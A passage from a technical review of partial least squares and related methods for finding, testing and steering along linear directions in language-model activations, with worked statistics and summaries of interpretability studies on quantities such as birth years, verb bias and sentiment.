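When the stable rank is low, PLS finds nearly the same line in every split, and only its sign can change. The held-out correlation is positive if both halves give the same sign and negative if they don't. All 50 results then depend on a single number, the correlation between the scores and the dominant direction, and their average does not follow the assumed distribution. In 25 simulated settings without any signal, the rule flagged every case in which the false-positive rate at the 5% or 10% level was too high,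 but it missed some in which the test was too cautious. At the 1% level, the approximation is less reliable even for data that pass the rule.

An exact test is available for other data. It keeps the splits fixed, shuffles the scores many times, and counts how often the shuffled scores give an average z at least as large as the real scores do. The direction of a single PLS component is a linear function of the scores, so the test can process all the shuffles without refitting the model. At 20,000 coordinates and 200 examples, the exact test took 15% longer than the fast test. It assumes that the examples are independent draws from the same population, and it is exact only for the first component.

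To test later components, one removes what the earlier ones explain and repeats the test, stopping at the first component that isn't significant. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki prove that this limits false positives in a version with one split. This version finds all the components in one half of the data, then tests in the other half whether each one correlates with what the earlier components leave unexplained. A false positive can only occur if the earliest useless component passes, so the chance of keeping any useless component is at most 5%. The proof assumes Gaussian data. A version that uses shuffling avoids this assumption but tests a slightly different hypothesis. There is no such proof for the version with 50 splits, but in simulations it kept components beyond the planted signal no more often than the nominal rate.

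### The word-pleasantness data

The main real data set has pleasantness ratings for 13,365 English words, each with its 300-coordinate word vector. Cross-validated R² was 0.601 with two components, 0.619 with three and 0.625 with four. Someone choosing the number of components by prediction would probably stop at two. Yet the fast test gave p-values of about 10⁻²⁴ for the third component and 10⁻¹¹ for the fourth. (The simulations support the approximation only at the 5% and 10% levels, so these tiny numbers shouldn't be taken literally.)

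The one-split test kept all five components that Lenartowicz and Plisiecki tried. The components' correlations with the part of the ratings that earlier components left unexplained were 0.74, 0.34, 0.21, 0.11 and 0.06. If each component gets the best possible coefficient, these correlations imply an R² of about 0.55 with one component, 0.60 with two, and 0.62 with three, four or five. The fifth component adds about 0.001.

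With 6,683 held-out words, any correlation above about 0.02 is significant at the 5% level, whereas with 500 a correlation of 0.06 would not have been significant. The number of significant components therefore tends to grow with the size of the data set, even if the relation between the vectors and the ratings stays the same.

A significant component predicts better than chance, but it is not necessarily a separate property, and its prediction may come from something that merely accompanies pleasantness. Rotating the components to make them easier to interpret further limits what can be claimed about each one, because rotation leaves their joint prediction unchanged but no test applies to any single rotated component.

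The third rotated component for English pleasantness has words such as "industrial", "containing" and "storage" at one end and "blessings", "faithful" and "compassion" at the other. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki interpret it as a correction to the leading direction, which in their view predicts ratings that are too high for emotionally charged words and too low for technical ones. To test alternative explanations, they replaced the word vectors with random numbers, and found that none of 60 fits was significant and the extreme words had nothing in common. The leading principal components of the word vectors, which don't use the ratings, had different extreme words from the third component.

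These checks make it unlikely that the contrast is an accident of the method, but the interpretation still depends on reading lists of 20 words. The interpretation also did not hold for vectors from XLM-R, a multilingual language model, averaged over up to 20 sentences per word. In those vectors, the second and third rotated components separated words by topic and part of speech, with food words in one group.

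### More coordinates than examples

Most of these simulations had far more examples than coordinates, which makes estimation easy. *Sparse partial least squares regression for simultaneous dimension reduction and variable selection* (Chun and Keleş, 2010) analyzes the case where the number of coordinates, D, grows with the number of examples, n. Under its assumptions, the PLS coefficients converge to the true ones if D/n goes to zero, but not if D/n approaches a positive constant.

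The earlier formula for the covariance direction's expected cosine, 1/√(1 + D/(n·r)), shows why. Here r is the ratio of the score's variance along v to the noise variance per coordinate. In the standard example, where r = 10, the cosine is 0.84. Doubling both the number of coordinates D and the number of sentences n leaves it at 0.84 if r stays the same, because the new coordinates add as much noise as the new sentences remove.

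For a given network, however, D is fixed, so ten times as many sentences would raise the cosine to 0.98. The theorem matters when a researcher moves to a larger network and hopes the same number of sentences will be enough.

The effect of adding coordinates depends on how much signal they carry. Chun and Keleş illustrate the problem with a fixed number of relevant variables and a growing number of irrelevant ones, a natural assumption for gene data. Their remedy, sparse PLS, sets small weights to zero. *Estimating sufficient reductions of the predictors in abundant high-dimensional regressions* (2012) instead covers cases in which most variables contribute some information. If doubling the number of coordinates also doubles the squared length of v, then r doubles and the cosine stays at 0.84 with the same number of sentences. The theorem can therefore be reconciled with a result by Cook and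 Forzani, cited in *Fundamentals of path analysis in the social sciences* (2020), that PLS predictions can converge at the usual √n rate whatever the relation between n and D.

Castelli, Gannaz and Marteau (2023), in *A non-asymptotic analysis of the single component PLS regression*, point out that Cook and Forzani's result needs strong assumptions about the data. Their own bound on the prediction error of one-component PLS holds for any n and D. The part of the error due to noise depends on the total variance of the inputs divided by the variance along the first PLS direction, and the number of coordinates matters only through that ratio. Thousands of low-variance coordinates therefore add little to this error. If the projections onto the estimated direction vary too little, Castelli and colleagues discard the estimate and predict the same value for every example. *A non-asymptotic upper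 bound in prediction for the PLS estimator* (2024) also identifies conditions under which the signal is too weak to control the error.

### Signals too weak to find

With one score, the covariance direction gets worse gradually as the signal weakens, whereas principal components have a sharp threshold. If the noise is equal in all directions and the data set is large, the first principal component is unrelated to v unless r exceeds √(D/n), which is about 2.02 with 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 sentences. The table gives the expected cosines with v at that ratio.

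| r | Covariance direction | First principal component |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0 |

The ratings are essential at r = 2 but add little at r = 10, because pleasantness is then already the largest source of variation. In real activations other properties usually vary more than pleasantness, so the first principal component may miss v at any signal strength.

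PLS also has a threshold when it relates two sets of high-dimensional data, such as the activations of two networks on the same sentences. In this setting, it finds the pair of directions, one in each set, whose projections have the largest covariance. With thousands of coordinates on both sides, some pairs will have a large covariance by chance. If the planted pair's covariance doesn't stand out from these, PLS returns directions that are noise, and their cosines with the planted directions go to zero as the data grow.

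The exact threshold comes from Mergny and Zdeborová (2025), in *Spectral Thresholds in Correlated Spiked Models*. Each of their two data sets contains one planted direction, and the examples' positions along the two directions have a correlation of ρ. Suppose that the signals are equally strong and that each set has as many coordinates as examples. Their condition then simplifies to

r > 2/(1 + √3·ρ)

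The threshold is 1.70 at ρ = 0.1 and 0.78 at ρ = 0.9. Principal component analysis of each set separately needs only r > 1, whatever the correlation. Below ρ = 0.58, it can therefore detect some signals that PLS can't. When the correlation is strong, PLS can detect signals that separate analysis can't, and a clear signal in one set can help it find a weak one in the other. The best possible method in this model uses the covariances within each set as well as those between them, and outperforms both.

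*High-Dimensional Partial Least Squares* (Léger and Chatelain, 2025) states that PLS detects the shared directions whenever separate principal component analyses detect all of them. By the formula above, this claim holds in the example only when ρ is at least 0.58. Both papers also report that one planted pair can produce two PLS components. In a simulation by Mergny and Zdeborová, the first two components came from the same planted pair, and the other pair appeared only in the third and fourth. Léger and Chatelain add that PLS can return directions that exist in only one of the data sets.

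These thresholds don't apply when each sentence has a single rating, a case that Léger and Chatelain explicitly exclude. With one score, PLS searches for only one direction, so it maximizes over fewer chance covariances. At r = 0.5 with as many sentences as coordinates, the expected cosine is 0.58, whereas two-set PLS would find nothing even with ρ = 1.

### Differences from real activations

The component simulations had 4,000 examples and 300 coordinates, or about 13 times as many examples as coordinates. The standard example has 1,000 sentences and 4,096 coordinates, or about four times as many coordinates as sentences. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki did not test linear probes of deep networks, and static word vectors have no later layers, so their simulations can't show how well a direction would steer a model.

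The noise in the planted scores was also independent of everything else about the vectors, which may not be true of the errors in real ratings. Real examples are also often related to one another. If a researcher writes 1,000 sentences by filling in 50 templates, random halves will contain the same templates, and a component that distinguishes the templates could pass the test even if it predicts nothing about sentences from new templates. Putting all sentences from a template into the same half prevents this.

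A more realistic simulation would start with the activations of real sentences, give each sentence a random score s, and add s·v to its activations for a chosen vector v. The true pattern v would be known, and the noise would have the correlations and extreme values of real activations. But the activations would still shift along a straight line in proportion to the score, and the score would be unrelated to topic, length or arousal. The simulation could therefore measure the error from real noise, but not the error from curved paths or from properties correlated with the score.

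## Graded quantities found and edited in language models

A trained language model has no planted direction to check an estimate against. Researchers can instead edit activations along the estimated direction and see whether the output changes by degrees. The studies that have tried this show that the best direction for predicting a quantity is not always the best for changing it.

### Places and dates

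In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether activations in the Llama 2 models contain the locations of places and the dates of people and works. They ran tens of thousands of names through each model and used ridge regression to fit linear probes that predict latitude and longitude, or dates, from the activation at the last token of each name. In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, R² on held-out names was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.84 for the death years of historical figures, and 0.36 for places in New York City, many of them obscure. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised R² by at most 0.015.

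A high R² doesn't prove that the model has a latitude direction. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that activations might contain only a separate yes-or-no direction for each country. A probe could then add up these directions, weighting each by the country's latitude, and place every town at the centre of its country. The covariance direction would have the same problem. If f_k is the direction for country k, p_k is the country's share of the places, and s_k is its average latitude, then

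c = Σ p_k·(s_k − s̄)·f_k

This looks like a latitude direction, although latitude exists only in the labels.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested this possibility by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. If the country directions are perpendicular, a probe trained without Italian places has no information about the Italian direction. They measured error as the share of places whose predictions land closer to the target's true location than the target's own prediction does, so guessing scores 0.5. In the largest model, leaving out a country raised the error for its places from 0.071 to 0.164. For historical figures, leaving out a whole century raised it only from 0.115 to 0.119. The probes usually put a missing country in the right direction relative to the others but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for real spatial features, since yes-or-no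 features for regions that cross borders could produce the same result.

"Language Models Represent Space and Time" reports a single neuron in the smallest Llama 2 model with weights similar to the probe direction. Its activation correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Fixing the neuron at different values changed the decade that the model predicted for a famous work. The paper doesn't include edits to activations along the probe direction itself.

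*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) edited activations along the direction of a probe that predicted the number the model was about to output. Pushing activations in layers 14 to 19 along this direction toward larger numbers made the model give a larger number than before in 73% of cases. This tests only whether the output changes in the intended direction, not whether a larger edit has a larger effect.

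### Birth years and populations

Heinzerling and Inui tested this second point. They took six properties from Wikidata (birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude) and sampled 1,000 well-known people or places for each. They asked the model a question such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and saved the activation at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers. The label was the model's own answer, whether or not it was correct. This suits an editing study, because the edit should change that answer.

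In Llama 2 13B, PLS with seven components predicted the birth years with an R² of 0.91. The first component alone reached 50% to 60% of that R², and the first two reached over 80%. Regression on principal components needed far more. By Heinzerling and Inui's count, it took 50 to 100 components in Gurnee and Tegmark's study, compared with 2 to 17 for PLS. When Heinzerling and Inui shuffled the labels or replaced the activations with random vectors, neither method found components that predicted anything.

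They conclude that most of the information about each property lies in a subspace of two to six dimensions. But as in the simulations with word vectors, a single direction could need that many components if the coordinates are correlated.

The labels also have long tails. Heinzerling and Inui print a random sample of ten people from their data, nine of them born between 1796 and 1957. The tenth, Paul de Vos, was born in 1590 and accounts for 71% of the sum of squared deviations from the sample's mean. Among 1,000 people, no one person would account for such a large share, but the covariance direction would still depend heavily on the few people from earlier centuries.

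For the edits, they added 80 different multiples of a single PLS direction, covering the range of the training data, to the activations of 100 new entities. They edited five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens around the end of the name, partly because later layers can undo a smaller edit. The last column of the table gives the average Spearman correlation between the amount added and the number in the answer.

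| Property (Llama 2 13B) | Best R² | Components used | Rank correlation of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 7 | 0.84 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 3 | 0.88 |
| Population | 0.79 | 5 | 0.65 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 17 | 0.55 |

Elevation was the hardest property to predict and the easiest of these four to edit. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the model encodes longitude and population less well because their edits were less monotonic, but predictions of both were much better than those of elevation. (Longitude also wraps around at 180 degrees, so no single direction can be monotonic everywhere.)

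Individual components show the same mismatch for birth year. The next table gives Llama 2 13B's answers for Popper, who was born in 1902, at the two ends of the editing range.

| PLS component | Lowest weight | Highest weight | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1815 | 1941 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1902 | 1955 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1902 | 1980 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 1858 | 1980 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 1880 | 2012 | 0.98 |
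| 6 | 1906 | 1929 | 0.39 |

Editing along the fifth component gives the most monotonic answers, even though the first four components already reach 95% of the best R² and the fifth adds almost nothing to prediction. The first component has the largest covariance with birth year, but as the edit moves downward along it, the model's answers drop to 1619 and then return to the nineteenth century. In this case, choosing a direction by its contribution to R² would have meant choosing a worse one for editing, though the result comes from one person and the best of six components will look good partly by luck.

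Rank correlation can also be high when the steps are very uneven. The unedited model gave the population of Zittau, a German town, as 40,000. The smallest upward edit along the first population component changed this to 10 million, and larger edits changed it to 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion, roughly the populations of China and the world. The rank correlation was 0.98. Heinzerling and Inui attribute the jumps partly to how the model splits numbers into tokens and partly to some numbers being common in its training text.

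In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found steadier steps for a simpler quantity, the order in which a text mentions things. Their texts listed seven objects in seven boxes ("The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M ..."), and the model had to name the contents of the first box. One principal component of the activations followed the order of mention. Adding one step along it usually changed the answer from the first object to the second, two steps changed it to the third, and so on. Some objects came up as the answer twice and others never did. Dai and colleagues suggest this happens because each position covers a range along the component, so a fixed step can stay within one range or skip over the next. They found the direction without labels, which is easier when little besides the order and the nouns varies between texts.

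### Side effects and a shared direction for size

Edits along the birth-year direction also changed the model's answers about other properties. The rank correlation was 0.68 for death years, compared with 0.84 for birth years. Across all the properties Heinzerling and Inui tested in Llama 2 13B, the rank correlation averaged 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the others. (The 0.85 is hard to reconcile with the figures for population and longitude above, which come from a separate analysis in the same paper.) In the smaller Llama 2 7B, the averages were 0.65 and 0.53, so the edits were hardly specific to the intended property.

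Some side effects are reasonable. If an edit moves a person's birth year a century later, the death year should also move later to stay consistent. But a general direction for larger numbers would also produce side effects. Such a direction could explain why elevation is easy to edit despite its low R², because any direction that makes the model output a larger number will score well if the only test is whether the number grows.

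Minegishi, Takagi and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction shared between numerical properties in Llama 3.1 8B, in a Japanese paper whose title translates as *Analysis and Application of a Scaling Vector Shared Between Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*. They transformed the values of each of nine properties to be close to normally distributed, which also reduces the influence of extreme values. They then fitted PLS to eight of the properties together and tested it on the ninth. It could order people by birth or death year, and places by area, without labels for that property. Latitude and longitude didn't share a direction with the other properties.

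They edited along PLS loadings instead of weight vectors. Adding one component's loading changes only that component's value. In the earlier two-coordinate example, adding the first loading, (1, 0.4), raises t₁ by 1 and leaves t₂ = 0.4·h₁ − h₂ unchanged. The disadvantage is that noise in the loading turns it 22 degrees away from v.

For each property, they chose the component with the strongest editing effect on 30 validation questions, and then tested it on up to 100 others. Choosing by effect avoids the problem that the Popper example revealed. For Diana Mosley, who was born in 1910, 21 settings produced ten different birth years. They ran from 1960 down to 1848 without a single step in the wrong direction. (The years fall as the weight rises because the sign of a PLS component is a convention of the software.)

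Side effects were largest between properties that predicted each other well. The same pairs also interfered when the researchers put example questions and answers about one property into the prompt before asking about another, without editing the activations. Birth and death years again affected each other strongly.

Birth and death years are correlated, so a shared direction could just reflect that correlation. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for this with partial rank correlations, which measure how well a direction fitted to one property predicts another after controlling for the actual relationship between the two. Regressing activations on pleasantness and arousal together makes a similar adjustment.

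*The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) tested edits on comparison questions, which require more than naming a larger number. It fitted five-component PLS models to numeric properties, edited activations along the resulting directions, and counted how often the model reversed its answer about which of two entities had the larger value. These edits reversed more answers than edits along random directions did. The gap was smaller for latitude, and the paper suggests that the direction may not matter much for that property.

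### Verb bias

Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, set a graded quantity, verb bias, to a chosen value instead of only pushing it up or down. English speakers can say "I gave her a book" or "I gave a book to her", and each verb favours one form to a different degree. Zhou and colleagues measured this bias from the model's probabilities as p(to-form) / (p(to-form) + p(other form)), averaged over many sentences with the same verb. A value of 1 means the model always prefers the form with "to".

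They edited steering vectors, not the activations of ordinary sentences. To make one, they gave Llama 2 13B a series of sentences that all used the same verb in the same form, saved the activation at the verb of the last sentence, and averaged over ten such series. They then added this average at the verb of a new sentence with a different verb and no preceding context. From layer 15 onward, vectors from to-form sentences increased the model's preference for the to-form for every verb, and vectors from the other form decreased it. Psycholinguists have long observed the same tendency, called priming, in people, who often repeat a sentence structure they have just heard.

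With 22 verbs, two forms and 50 vectors for each combination, there were 2,200 steering vectors. The editing method has five steps:

1. Project the vectors onto their first 50 principal components.
2. Divide each component by its standard deviation. Call the resulting list of 50 numbers z.
3. Fit a beta regression, which is designed for scores between 0 and 1: g(ŝ) = β₀ + β·z, where g stretches that interval over the whole number line.
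4. To move a vector to the target score s*, add Δz = β·(g(s*) − g(ŝ))/|β|². This is the smallest change in z that makes the regression predict s*.
5. Undo the scaling and the projection to get an edited steering vector.

In the reported results, they applied the fourth step only to the five components with the largest coefficients.

Without an edit, verbs with a stronger bias toward the to-form produced vectors that pushed the model further toward that form. In the "flip" condition, Zhou and colleagues changed each verb's bias from b to 1 − b, and this relation reversed. In the two "fully biased" conditions, they moved every verb's bias to the same extreme, near 0 in one condition and near 1 in the other, and the differences between verbs nearly disappeared.

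The fully biased conditions are a more convincing test than the flip condition. In the flip condition, the size and sign of each edit depend on the verb's bias, so any direction that makes the model favour the to-form could reverse the relation if the edits are large enough. In the fully biased conditions, the edits have to cancel the existing effect of each verb's bias to make the differences disappear. The relation would partly remain if the edits were too small and would reverse if they were too large.

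### What the verb-bias edit moves along

The formula adds a multiple of β, a vector of regression coefficients. In the original activation coordinates, such an edit would move along the filter, but here the rescaling changes the direction. Let u_j be the jth principal component, as a vector of length one, and σ_j the standard deviation along it, so that z_j = u_j·(h − μ)/σ_j. These coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so least squares gives each one a coefficient equal to its covariance with the score:

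β_j = (u_j·c)/σ_j

Turning a change in z_j back into a change in the activation means multiplying it by σ_j and by u_j. The standard deviations cancel, and the edit is a multiple of

Σ (u_j·c)·u_j

where the sum runs over the edited components. This is the part of the covariance direction c that lies within those components. The method therefore predicts with the filter and edits along the pattern. This is also why the edit is minimal only in a particular sense: it is the smallest one when distance is measured in standard deviations, so moving along a direction in which the vectors vary a lot counts as a small change.

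The result is exact for least squares in any sample, because principal components are always uncorrelated in the data used to find them. It is only approximate for beta regression, which Zhou and colleagues used for verb bias. They used least squares for a second quantity, described below.

They write that the principal components are not strictly necessary, and that one could fit the regression to the original activations and edit along its coefficients. In the two-coordinate example, that edit would move along (1, −0.8), which is 39 degrees from v, while the rescaled version moves exactly along v. They defend the components mainly as a way to get more stable estimates, but the rescaling also determines the edit's direction.

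Under proportional encoding, adding v to an activation raises the least-squares prediction by only R² points, because predictions from noisy data stay closer to the average than the true scores do. The formula therefore adds v/R² to raise the prediction by a full point. In the two-coordinate example this is 1.36·v, so the edited activation goes past the typical activation for the target score.

Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between editing one component, five components and all 50. With one component, the edit moves along a principal component, and the regression only selects that component and sets the sign and size of the change. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the regression found a better direction than principal components would have.

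The regression may also have identified individual verbs instead of their bias, because it has 51 coefficients and the 2,200 vectors have only 22 different scores. To check this, Zhou and colleagues fitted it to 21 verbs and predicted the bias of the remaining one. The rank correlation across verbs was weak up to layer 7, rose to about 0.8 around layer 10, and was stable in later layers. But the edits had an effect at layer 5, where the predictions for new verbs were poor, so they may have worked there by changing information about particular verbs.

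### Information that the steering vectors contain but do not use

People show stronger priming when a sentence structure is unexpected for its verb, as though they were learning from a prediction error. Earlier work by Zhou and colleagues found the same effect in language models given the preceding sentences in their prompt. The steering vectors did not reproduce it. Verbs that already favoured the to-form pushed the model furthest toward it, even though the to-form is least surprising with those verbs.

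Zhou and colleagues then asked whether the vectors contained the error at all, defined as e = b − x, where b is the verb's bias and x is 1 if the preceding sentences used the to-form and 0 if they didn't. A linear regression predicted e for new verbs with a rank correlation of up to 0.91. From layer 15 onward, editing e changed the model's preferences in the pattern that learning from errors would predict, but the same edits at layer 10 had no significant effect. Adding the unedited vectors doesn't produce the corresponding behaviour, even though a regression can read the error from them.

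Much of the 0.91 correlation could come from the form alone. The error is positive for every verb when x is 0 and negative for every verb when x is 1. If the correlation covers all 44 combinations of verb and form, a regression that detected only the form would already reach 0.87. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that information about the form partly dominates this variable. The form could be classified almost perfectly from about layer 5, so the later success of the edits is better evidence that the vectors combine form and bias than the correlation is.

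### Political position

The same arithmetic applies to political scores. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) used DW-NOMINATE, a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) that political scientists calculate from votes in the US Congress. They prompted three models to write a statement by each of 552 politicians and fitted ridge probes to the activations. Each probe used the output of a single attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, rather than a whole layer; Llama 2 7B has 1,024 attention heads.

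The best single head in each model predicted the scores of held-out politicians with a rank correlation of about 0.85. Averaging the predictions of the best 32 heads raised the correlation to between 0.86 and 0.89, and nonlinear probes did no better overall. The same probes, trained only on politicians, also ranked news outlets by political slant when the models imitated those outlets, with a correlation of 0.80 for Llama 2.

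However, the two parties in that Congress were similar in size and hardly overlapped on the scale, so a probe that detected only a politician's party would get a rank correlation of about 0.87. These figures show that the activations contain information about political position, but not that the models distinguish a moderate Democrat from a left-wing one. Correlations within each party would test this. The news outlets help check that the probes haven't just memorised names, but a simple left-right split could also explain much of that result.

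Kim and colleagues also edited the most predictive heads and report that this made the models' answers more liberal or more conservative. The result supports the claim that the direction affects the output, though the same shifts could occur if the heads represented only party.

### Emotion, morality and difficulty

Sun and colleagues used both yes-or-no and continuous labels to get their valence direction. They first computed a vector for each emotion from a difference of means. They then asked the model to rate the emotion words for valence and arousal, and fitted ridge regressions from the principal components of the emotion vectors to those ratings. The fitted values correlated with the ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. The vectors differed mainly in valence, while arousal was spread over several smaller components. Each emotion is one data point, so there are few points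 to fit, and high correlations are easier to get than they would be with thousands of sentences.

*Value Entanglement* (2026) tested a morality direction by removing it while the model rated how moral various actions were. Removing it in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B lowered the correlation between the model's ratings and human ratings from 0.92 to 0.68. The direction affects the ratings, but most of the agreement with human ratings remains without it. Other directions may carry the same information, or later layers may compute it again.

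Problem difficulty is straightforward to predict from a model's activations but not to edit. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, fitted linear probes to 60 models, using 500 problems from each of several collections. The best rank correlation was 0.88 for competition mathematics problems, with difficulty scores based on how often people solved them, and 0.58 for school-level problems, with scores based on how often other language models solved them. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent human difficulty better. But the two collections also contain different problems, and language models' success rates are noisy, so the source of the labels may not fully explain the gap.

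They then steered the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along the probe's coefficients while it solved problems from another collection. Steering toward "easy" raised accuracy at every level of difficulty, particularly at the strongest setting, −3. Steering toward "hard" mostly lowered accuracy, although accuracy on the hardest problems rose at a setting of +1. In one example, the unedited model repeated a meaningless word until it reached its length limit, while the model steered at −3 wrote a short solution that used code and gave the right answer.

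This result doesn't show that the edit lowered the model's estimate of how hard the problems were. The experiment measured accuracy, and the successful edits also shortened the answers and made the model write more code. A direction that stopped the repetition for an unrelated reason would have improved accuracy too. To test difficulty, one could have the steered model rate the problems and check whether its ratings fall steadily as the edit gets stronger.

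### Graded steering along a binary direction

Researchers can also find a direction from yes-or-no labels and treat positions along it as degrees. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) trained a logistic probe on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for 190,491 tweets to distinguish those of Republican members of Congress from those of Democrats. It then used the projection onto the probe as a graded partisan score for other texts. A random Republican tweet scored higher than a random Democratic one 93.5% of the time. But the training labels didn't indicate how partisan each tweet was, so a mild tweet with a party slogan could easily score higher than an extreme one in unusual words.

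Under proportional encoding, a binary direction is a reasonable choice for steering, since the difference of means points along v however the scores are split. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) steers political opinions with the difference of means between opposing classes rather than with probe weights, because it is simpler and had worked better in earlier research. The length of this difference matches the gap between the two groups, but binary labels don't show how many points that gap represents. With graded scores, a researcher can at least use c/σ² to calculate how much to add for a change of two points.

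Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, combined a binary direction with graded strengths to study how much listeners read into weak words. "Some pets sleep in the sun" strongly suggests "not all", whereas "the soup is warm" only weakly suggests "not hot". Cho took 121 such pairs of weak and strong words from four earlier studies with human participants and sorted them into five grades by how strongly people draw the inference. Each item had one sentence with the weak word, one with the strong word, and one with "not" and the strong word.

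The direction was the average difference between the activations of the "not all" and the "all" sentences. Cho added α times this direction to the activation of the "some" sentence, and counted the inference as present if the result had a higher cosine similarity with "not all" than with "all". When α was the same for every pair, nearly all pairs shifted, and the rank correlation between pairs' results before and after steering was close to zero in all four models. When α depended on the grade and was largest for the strongest grade, the correlation was between 0.27 and 0.39. Cho concludes that the activations encode the degrees of inference and that graded steering recovers them.

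The design makes much of this result unavoidable. Let p and l be the activations of the "not all" and "all" sentences, and suppose that they are equally long. The edited activation a + α·d is closer to p than to l whenever

a·(p − l) + α·d·(p − l) > 0

The direction d is an average of differences like p − l, so the second term is normally positive and grows with α. A large enough α will therefore change the outcome for almost any pair, and larger values for the stronger grades will change it for more of the pairs in those grades. The degrees come at least partly from the human data used to set α. The edited activations never went back into the model, so the experiment measured distances between activations, not how the model interprets a sentence.

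The flip condition in the verb-bias study has a milder version of this problem, because the label also determines the size of the edit there. One could avoid the problem in Cho's setting by increasing α separately for each pair until the inference appears, then comparing those thresholds with the human ratings. If the activations encode how strongly "some" suggests "not all", the pair "some" and "all" should need a smaller α than "warm" and "hot".

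## Comparisons of the methods on trained models

Most of the studies of graded quantities used one method for finding a direction and then tested what it could do. Other researchers have compared several methods on the same activations, but with binary labels: true or false answers, positive or negative reviews, land or water backgrounds. Their goals also differ, and a method that detects a concept better than the others can be worse at steering with it.

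Early studies compared a trained probe with the difference of means. According to Sadeghi and Becker, Marks and Tegmark (2024) found that the difference of means can steer better, while Wu and colleagues (2025), who built the AxBench benchmark, found that the two can detect a concept equally well and still steer differently. Comparing only these two directions doesn't show whether a direction between them would work better. A direction may also seem to steer better only because it disturbs the model more.

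### Detection and steering at a fixed side effect

Sadeghi and Becker addressed both problems. They used the ridge-type family described earlier, which runs from a filter to the difference of means as the penalty λ grows. They tested 13 penalties from 0.001τ to 1000τ, where τ is the average within-class variance per coordinate, and added the difference of means as the end point. They used activations from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, taken a little under halfway through each model's layers. The labels were true or false for answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and positive or negative for Yelp reviews.

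For detection, they projected held-out texts onto each direction and computed the AUROC, which is the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it (0.5 for guessing). For steering, they added the direction to the activations and recorded how far the model's preference moved. For TruthfulQA, this preference was the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the best false one, and for reviews, it was the log-odds of positive against negative words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

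They compared the effects of all directions at strengths that caused the same amount of side effect. The side effect was the change in the model's next-word predictions on 200 neutral sentences, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They set this amount to match the change that the difference of means caused at a modest strength, which was a tenth of the activation's length in Llama and Qwen and a hundredth in Gemma.

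Detection was best near λ = τ, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the difference of means. Steering was strongest much closer to the difference of means, at λ between 10τ and 316τ, although in the main experiment the strongest direction was always somewhat short of it. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions lay further toward the difference of means than the best probing directions, although the two ranges could overlap.

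The table gives steering effects as multiples of the effect of the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker used one held-out set to choose the best direction in the family and another to measure its effect.

| Concept and model | λ = τ, original texts | λ = τ, matched texts | Best direction, original texts | Best direction, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
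| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

When the directions came from the last token of reviews cut to 120 words, an intermediate direction steered sentiment 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of means. This advantage depended on a mismatch between those texts and the steering prompts, which contained only the first 24 words of a review and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts instead, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. In Llama, the difference of means computed from the steering prompts had a larger effect than the earlier one (1.04 against 0.85) and half the side effect. It therefore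 seems wise to estimate a direction from activations at the same position, and in the same kind of text, where it will later be added.

The truthfulness results for Gemma were the opposite. Removing an instruction from the steering prompt cut the effect of the difference of means from 0.56 to 0.19, and the direction at λ = τ then steered 30% more strongly than the difference of means. The best steering direction was still further along the family than the best probing direction, but that probe would have been a better choice for steering than the difference of means.

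### Why a good probe can steer badly

Sadeghi and Becker tested a simple explanation, that only the part of the added vector along the difference of means affects the output. Any other direction's effect would then be proportional to its cosine with the difference of means, multiplied by how much more strongly it can be added within the side-effect budget. At the probing end of the family, the cosine is between 0.25 and 0.46, and the direction can be added 1.3 to 1.5 times as strongly. At λ = τ, this predicts 33% to 63% of the effect of the difference of means.

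The same calculation shows how an intermediate direction can steer better than the difference of means. If it disturbs neutral text less per unit of length, it can be added at a greater length, which may outweigh its lower cosine with the difference of means. For sentiment at λ = 100τ, the calculation predicts gains of 12% in Llama and 19% in Qwen. The measured gains were 29% and 51%, so the component orthogonal to the difference of means must also have contributed to the steering.

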